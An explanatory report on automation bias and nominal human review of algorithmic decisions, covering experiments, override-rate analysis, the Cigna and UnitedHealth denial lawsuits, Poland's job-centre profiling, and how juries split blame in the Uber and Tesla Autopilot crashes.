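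Gaudeul and colleagues also argue that deciders overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their evidence for this is weaker, since those preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it. The model added a bias to those the professionals already had.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

Reviewers also change recommendations that were right. The invented example left out these errors, but they can outweigh the ones a reviewer catches. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each difference in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

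An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern in a much larger collection. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI fell 0.35 short of either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 analysis in which people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. A firm can fairly say that its staff became 14 percentage points more accurate with the system, and someone harmed by an override can fairly reply that the staff made the system 4 points less accurate.

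Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because more than 90 percent of the variation between results in the update reflects real differences rather than chance. MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI did best on tasks where people working alone outperformed the AI. That suggests reviewers are most useful where they have information the model lacks, such as whether a criminal record belongs to the applicant.

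De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied call screeners at a child-welfare hotline who used a system that scored the risk to a child. The screeners often rejected erroneous scores. They were doing their real work, and they had the details of the call as well as the score. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that most of the bail judges they studied made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm than they would have made by following it.

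Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Lenders and employers have the same difficulty. A bank learns which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so reviewers who wrongly confirm refusals may never get feedback. The professionals in the European experiment complained about this in interviews and wanted better guidance on when to override.

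Radiologists can also give advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists discounted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

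Some studies also find that combining human and AI input improves results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* covers more than 2,100 case descriptions diagnosed by both medical professionals and five AI models. Combining their diagnoses was more accurate than using either source alone, especially on open-ended questions. But pooling separate opinions differs from asking a doctor to approve a diagnosis already on the screen. In recruitment, *Better Together* (2025) found that candidates shortlisted using information from AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from CVs. The AI interviews supplied new information about the candidates, which a bare score does not.

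### What makes reviewers more or less deferential

People defer more to a machine's recommendation when they see it before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this effect in laypeople and, to the researchers' surprise, in doctors. Deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

Kahn and colleagues reversed the order. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. Recording a first answer let the researchers see directly when advice changed someone's mind. But because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show whether that order reduced deference. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task.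 Military training may explain the difference, or the cadets who volunteered may have been unusually careful.

**Rare errors.** Reviewers can find a system's errors harder to catch when it makes fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Most experiments use frequent errors, because a study with two errors in a thousand cases would need a very large sample. The advice was wrong in 30 percent of Dratsch's main set and in half the cases given to the treatment group in Pakistan. Reviewers who see an error once a week may do worse than these participants.

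**Workload and the difficulty of checking.** People defer more to advice as it becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four small workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Neither the workshops nor the American hiring experiment had a comparison group with more time, so both are weak evidence about the effect of time pressure. The experiment with doctors in Pakistan shows that ample time is not enough on its own. Time probably matters most when the reviewer has something to look up, and real organisations often allow far less than the doctors had.

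**Explanations.** The same review of medical education finds that explaining recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. An explanation is more useful if it points to a fact that the reviewer can check, such as the date of a conviction.

**Warnings and training.** In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. Those who had read a short message saying that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes were less likely to adopt its errors. But the doctors in Pakistan still made mistakes after 20 hours of training, and the European professionals followed a fair model no more readily than one they knew might discriminate. A warning may work better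 when reviewers can see the error in the image than when they need outside knowledge to find it.

**Personal accountability.** In a laboratory study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. At work, it also matters who the reviewer answers to. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and said they would not challenge its guidelines. A reviewer who must justify overrides to a manager, but not approvals, has a reason to defer to the machine.

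Reviewers' own accounts of how much they defer to machine advice are also unreliable. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but they did not reliably distinguish good influence from bad. Some participants in the American hiring study followed recommendations they called unimportant. A reviewer who testifies that the score made no difference, as the judge did in Loomis's case, may be sincere but mistaken.

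Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations, where no real jobs or patients are at stake. The child-welfare and bail studies, however, examined real decisions, as did *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot before seeing patients. The researchers found no detectable systematic difference between the assisted doctors' notes and the others. This result is decent evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text. It is little evidence of whether they would have noticed a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any, and doing so in the care of real patients would be hard to justify.

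### What an override rate can show

Courts and regulators will more often have an override rate than experimental results. The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong (e), what share of its errors the reviewer catches (c), and what share of its correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly changes (f).

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

One number cannot reveal three unknowns. Suppose three firms each review 10,000 recommendations, every one of which is simply right or wrong.

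| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 180 | 200 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations they wrongly change | 20 | 0 | 900 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions without review | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Firms A and B have the same override rate, but Firm A's reviewers catch 90 percent of a good system's errors, while Firm B's catch 10 percent of a bad system's. Firm C has the highest rate and would look the most conscientious in an audit, but its reviewers make five times as many wrong decisions as the system would have made alone. Under a rule that required a minimum override rate of, say, 5 percent, Firm C would pass and Firm A would fail. The rule would also encourage reviewers to change recommendations just to reach the target.

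A 2 percent override rate alone is therefore not enough for a claimant to prove nominal review or for a firm to prove that its system is accurate. The rate is more informative alongside other records. If Firm B's reviewers approve most files in ten seconds without opening them, inattention explains the low rate much better than accuracy does. A sudden fall in the system's accuracy with no rise in overrides would also suggest inattention.

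A firm could measure the missing quantities using the experimenters' method. It could mix 100 recommendations that experts know to be wrong into the ordinary queue, and stop the resulting decisions before they affect anyone. Firm A's reviewers would catch about 90 and Firm B's about 10, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Adding 100 recommendations known to be correct would identify Firm C, whose reviewers would change about nine of them.

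The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, since reviewers may easily spot a misspelled name but miss a conviction that belongs to someone else. They would also have to be rare, because a sudden increase in errors might make reviewers more attentive, and the firm would then be measuring how they behave during a test. The exercise would not detect the kind of bias in the American hiring experiment, where every individual recommendation was defensible. To detect that, someone has to compare outcomes between groups, and ideally also with the choices reviewers made before they saw any advice.

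## Nominal review in insurance and public services

Outsiders rarely see the results of tests like these. Most of what they know about reviewers inside insurers and public agencies comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and official statistics, and the organisations dispute much of it. In the cases against the American insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, no court has yet decided what the reviewers did. The figures for a Polish scheme for sorting unemployed people are better, but they don't include how long the clerks took.

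### Cigna's PxDx

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor living in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, she denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

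The claim had gone through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them. Software compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code and pays the claim automatically if the two match. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. As with CrimSAFE, software sorts the cases and a person signs the refusal, although Cigna says that PxDx uses no algorithms or AI.

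Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents cited by ProPublica. That is about 100 hours of work. At ten minutes per claim, it would have taken 50,000 hours. Three medical directors together signed at least 264,000 denials in the first two months of that year. Cigna sends doctors no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

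Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. They wrote that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and Cigna's list doesn't mention such records either. If the directors had only the claim form, giving them ten minutes instead of one second might not have helped much, because they would have had little more to read.

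Nobody outside Cigna knows how often the doctors disagreed with the software. ProPublica could not establish what share of the mismatched claims a doctor decided to pay. Cigna says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that PxDx checks, but no doctor reviews those, so that figure does not measure disagreement.

Cigna's economics differed from those of the invented firm in the cost model, which had to choose between two kinds of review. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Staff estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A full review of each claim could easily have cost more than that.

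Without nominal review, Cigna would probably have paid the claims. A law that forced it to examine every file properly might lead it to deny fewer claims rather than to deny them more accurately. Patients with valid claims would gain, but plans would also pay for some tests that didn't help the patient. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, defended it on that ground, and Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

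### What the court decided in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and five other members of Cigna-administered plans sued in California in 2023. They alleged that PxDx had denied their claims, even though their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reply in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna's reading of the plans, which let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with their plain language. He reached the same result under a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.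 He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

These were rulings on whether the complaint stated a valid claim, so Drozd had to assume that the 1.2-second figure was true and did not make a finding on it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using the PxDx process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

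Cigna also won in part. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms entitling them to the tests. Three of the six, including Kisting-Leung, also lost their PxDx claims. Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx never handled their bills, and they had no contrary evidence, so he held that their denials were not traceable to it. A claimant therefore has to connect the system to her own case, even when she alleges a broken promise.

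The surviving claims did not require proof that a careful doctor would have approved payment, so the remedy is uncertain. Drozd held that the plaintiffs could seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, but did not decide whether they could also get money. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class certification at the end of October.

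### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns patients who needed care in a nursing facility after a serious illness or injury. They belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The software, nH Predict, came from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth and estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. If the insurer then stops paying, the patient has to leave or pay the bill, which reached $70,000 for some plaintiffs, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

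The estate of Gene Lokken and other members allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgment, and that it disciplined and dismissed staff who did not follow it. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours either way for a predicted stay of 20 days. If this is accurate, coordinators had little freedom to act on what they knew about patients, although they had a good deal of information about each one and some met patients in person.

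UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that physicians make the coverage decisions. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the dispute over whether the tool did more than guide care planning. In a 2024 brief, the company denied using nH Predict at all, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). But it later argued that older documents were irrelevant because it had not used the tool before July 2019, which suggests that it did use the tool afterwards, though not that the tool decided anything.

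In the 2025 ruling, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about members' care. A court could compare that promise with what happened without applying any state rule on how to run a Medicare plan.

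Tunheim also excused the members from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to a final ruling. He took both allegations as true for the purpose of the motion and held that further appeals would have been futile.

UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over much of what an outsider would need to tell nominal from meaningful review:

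- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this kind of care;
- records of the company's internal AI Review Board concerning the tool;
- projected savings on such care from the purchase of naviHealth.

UnitedHealth did not have to produce the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines built into the tool. That will make it harder to show why a particular prediction was wrong. But the remaining claims are about who decided, and the disciplinary records are probably more useful than the code for showing that.

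The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing supports the plaintiffs, but other changes that came with naviHealth may also have contributed to the increase, and the denial rate does not show how many denials were wrong. No public data show how long the medical directors spent on each case or how often they deviated from the software's prediction.

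The case has since turned to damages. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says that one measure of damages is the amount by which members overpaid for their insurance, because they paid for review by clinicians and allegedly did not get it. This measure largely avoids the but-for problem, because members paid for a doctor's review even if a conscientious doctor would also have cut short their care. The plaintiffs would instead have to show how much less the plans would have been worth without the promise of clinical review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked permission to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that it had waited too long.

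### What successful appeals show

The best-known figure in the Lokken case is the complaint's allegation that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, describes social media posts that presented this as a "90% error rate" for the AI. The allegation is much narrower because it covers only the denials that somebody appealed.

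Few people appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of people would contest a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 5 percent of the patients appeal and 90 percent of the appeals succeed. The insurer then reverses 450 denials, and nobody checks the 9,500 that were not appealed. From the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 4.5 percent, if all the unchecked denials were correct, to 99.5 percent, if all were wrong.

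People with strong cases may appeal more often, which would put the true rate well below 90 percent. But very ill patients may be the least able to appeal, and people may not contest a bill for a few hundred dollars, however wrong it is. A failed appeal also doesn't prove that the first decision was right. Van Terheyden had to challenge his denial twice. A second Cigna doctor upheld it, partly because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, before an outside reviewer ruled that the test was justified.

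A successful appeal doesn't always prove that the original denial was wrong. Cigna says its directors overturn denials when patients or their doctors send information that was missing from the original claim. And if UnitedHealth paid late-stage claims to avoid a final ruling, as the plaintiffs allege, some of its reversals were legal tactics. To estimate the overall error rate, an insurer or regulator would have to re-examine a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody contested.

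Reversal rates are better evidence of what the company knew. An insurer that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to check the denials that were not appealed, and the Lokken plaintiffs use the figure mainly to show the company's knowledge.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

In 2014 Poland introduced a national system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk at the local job centre interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which combined them with facts such as age, education and disability. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from employment, could get very little.

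The clerk saw the profile and had the authority to change it, so the government could say that a person made the final decision and the computer only gave advice. According to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied the scheme, clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. Panoptykon attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the system was objective.

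A low override rate can also mean that a system is accurate. The Polish rate is weaker evidence still, because the clerks entered the answers themselves. A clerk who thought that someone belonged in the second profile could have recorded a doubtful answer more favourably, and the statistics would have shown no override. The rate therefore measures only how often clerks openly rejected a result, which may understate their influence. Unlike Cigna's directors, the clerks had just spoken to the person concerned, so a lack of information is less likely to explain their deference.

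The scheme ended because of a legal defect that had little to do with clerks. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged it, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data the system could use. The government could have passed such a statute, but it abolished the profiles in 2019.

### Whether the reviewer helped the defendant

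In none of these cases has the claimants' side so far had to prove that a better reviewer would have reached a different result.

| Case | Legal theory that carried it | Effect of having a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | Plan terms promising a medical director's decision, and a statutory duty to have a licensed professional decide | The promise of a doctor became the basis of the claim, and the signature did not defeat it |
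| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Contract terms promising decisions by clinical staff and physicians | The promise kept the case alive, but the physicians' role is still the main defence |
| Polish profiling | Constitutional limits on what a ministry may regulate | Made little difference to the ruling |

Both insurers would probably have been better protected if their documents had promised less. Members would have had a much weaker contract claim if the plans had disclosed that software compares the codes and a doctor approves the results in batches. That disclosure would not have helped Cigna under the California statute, which requires a professional's decision regardless of the plan's terms.

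Cigna would have been worse off without the doctors, because it would then have broken the statute openly. Their signatures gave the company an argument, though it failed on the facts alleged. The signatures may also help at the next stage, because Cigna says that the circumstances differ "from claim to claim" and that a court therefore cannot decide thousands of them together. If some doctors read some claims, each member might have to prove how her own claim was handled. Records showing that nearly every denial took about a second would badly undermine that defence.

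Causation still limits what claimants can recover. Three plaintiffs were removed from the PxDx claims on causation grounds, and the issue would arise again in Lokken if a member sought compensation for an injury that worsened after she left a nursing facility. She would probably have to show that a physician free to ignore the prediction would have kept approving payment for her care.

### New rules for health insurers

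California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the ban covers other software tools, an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did, that its system only matches codes. A licensed professional must make the decision and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

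That list is the main improvement on the older statute in the Cigna case, which specified who must decide but not what they must review. A director who sees only two codes and a coverage policy would have trouble meeting the new requirement. However, SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, and an insurer could argue that clinical history is not "applicable" to a simple blood test. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires medical directors to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

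State laws like these leave large gaps. Federal law generally exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from state insurance rules, and it overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, as Tunheim's ruling shows. Since 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Officials have told the plans that an algorithm may help predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending it. Under that rule, using nH Predict would be lawful as UnitedHealth describes it but unlawful as the plaintiffs describe it, and regulators still have to find out which account is accurate.

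Medicare is also introducing AI into its traditional programme. Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Software can help approve a request quickly, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Concentrating reviewers on refusals is sensible, and in the cost model it cut the cost of careful review to a fifth.

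The payment terms are more worrying. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance, so the company earns more when the clinicians it hires confirm refusals. Medicare does let providers resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician, which gives some protection to patients whose doctors have time to do so.

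There is still little evidence about how WISeR's clinicians treat the software's recommendations. The overall approval rate would be of little use because, like Cigna's 94 percent, it mixes cases that software cleared with cases that a clinician examined. It would be more useful to know how often clinicians approve requests that the software marked for refusal, how long they spend on each one, and what independent doctors conclude about a random sample of the refusals.

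## How juries divide blame between person and system

The insurance cases have mostly been about what companies promised, so no jury has yet had to divide the blame for a wrong denial between a doctor and the company behind the software. Injury cases raise that question directly. Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns a percentage of responsibility to each party whose carelessness or defective product contributed to the harm, unless a later act was a superseding cause. Claimants who were careless themselves recover less, or in some states nothing.

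The jury's percentages don't always determine who pays. Suppose software marks a scan as normal, a radiologist agrees after ten seconds, and the patient suffers $3 million of harm. The jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the radiologist, 30 percent on the developer and 10 percent on the hospital, which gave her too little time. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. If the radiologist has $1 million of insurance and no other assets, the patient receives $2.2 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the missing $800,000 from the developer or the hospital, which must then try to recover it from the radiologist. Some states use one of these rules, and many use a mixture.

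### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident with a complex automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that poorly designed oversight of AI can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

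Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, so her paper can't show how often people are blamed for accidents they had little control over. She also doesn't say how little control someone must have before blaming them is unfair, and the best-known case since her paper is hard to judge.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed in the 2018 Uber crash, was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and that Uber had disabled the emergency braking built into the car, a Volvo, whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

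The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was safety driver Rafaela Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

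The Vasquez case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and probably enough time to use them, which is far more control than a nominal reviewer has over a refusal. It is harder to defend the fact that nobody answered in criminal court for the decisions that left one person alone with a monotonous task and no backup. Such decisions are, however, more difficult to prosecute, because several managers may each have made a small part of them and none may have had a guilty state of mind.

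On the civil side, Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, and no jury ever divided the fault. Vasquez was working for Uber, so in a lawsuit her carelessness would ordinarily have counted as the company's, and blaming her would not have reduced what Uber owed by much.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a Florida jury divided blame for a crash between Tesla and a driver who did not work for the company. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S. He had turned on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, and then pressed the accelerator, taking the car from 45 to 62 miles an hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon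 Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee, the driver, never denied that he had looked away. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he told the emergency operator so minutes after the crash. He later accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at the sign, and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

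The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed the car badly and failed to warn drivers adequately. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, they said the car should have had three features:

- a location limit that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
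- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

There was good evidence that Tesla knew drivers were not supervising the system. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. According to the district court's order, Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict the feature. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had urged carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better, and Tesla had not responded.

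The car's sensors had also detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which is close to a definition of nominal review. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also reach for their phones, and that some run the same stop sign. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had relied on the car to cover for him, but agreed it would be speculative to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot. The jurors had to compare the crash with a hypothetical drive without Autopilot, and a court would have to make the same kind of comparison for a refusal that no reviewer had considered without AI help.

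The jurors put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Compensatory damages came to about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but Florida lets a jury assign fault to someone who is not on trial. Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share, about $86 million, from Tesla.

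The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These made up more than four-fifths of what the company owed, although it bore only a third of the fault. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

### After the trial

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. In its motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot or evidence about other accidents. It also argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded against the defendant itself, which would have reduced the $200 million in punitive damages to about $127 million. The $200 million is well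 under the cap if the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so the jury's division of fault could affect punitive as well as compensatory damages.

Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

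In its brief, the Chamber argues that the three features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a design by what was feasible when the company made it. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause other collisions. That is a fair objection to the third feature. The Chamber's argument is weaker for the other two, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 with a driver-assistance system that monitored the driver by camera and worked only on mapped highways. Such a system would not have been steering on McGee's road, though he might still have dropped his phone and crashed.

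The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in another Autopilot case seek punitive damages. Florida's attorney general has also filed a brief in the appeal. Electrek reports that the brief overlaps with a state bill that died in committee in March 2026 and would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems.

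The verdict is evidence against a strong version of Elish's claim, though one verdict doesn't show how juries generally see these cases, and two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. The jurors heard a driver admit nearly everything and still also blamed the company, apparently because they learned what it knew about drivers like him. A developer whose logs show a customer's reviewers approving a file every ten seconds could face similar evidence.

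### Mock jurors and radiologists

Experiments with mock jurors can show how a jury's decision would change if the machine had given different advice, or none, which a real verdict cannot show. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public considered malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest on a patient's scan. The patient with the chest abnormality died after a delay in treatment.

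Some participants read that no AI was involved. Others read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality or had found it, and some of these participants also learned the system's error rates. The table gives results for the brain bleed case from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and from a follow-up on the same case, described below.

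| Study | What the mock jurors read | Share against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI flagged the scan, then the radiologist read it once | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | Radiologist read it before and after the AI flagged it | 53% |

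The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in every case, but the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose by nearly 20 percentage points when the AI was correct. It fell by only about six points when the AI made the same mistake, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Information about the AI's error rates helped radiologists more than that. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as close to infallible and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they know that it isn't.

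The follow-up study, published in March 2026, had 282 participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes two versions of the case, in both of which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleed. Jurors judged the radiologist much more favorably when she had also read the scan before seeing the AI result. Her 53 percent is close to the figure for a radiologist with no AI, although the two figures come from separate samples.

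However, the careful radiologist, unlike the other, both formed an independent view and read the scan twice, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Jurors might have been just as lenient towards someone who read the scan twice after the AI had flagged it.

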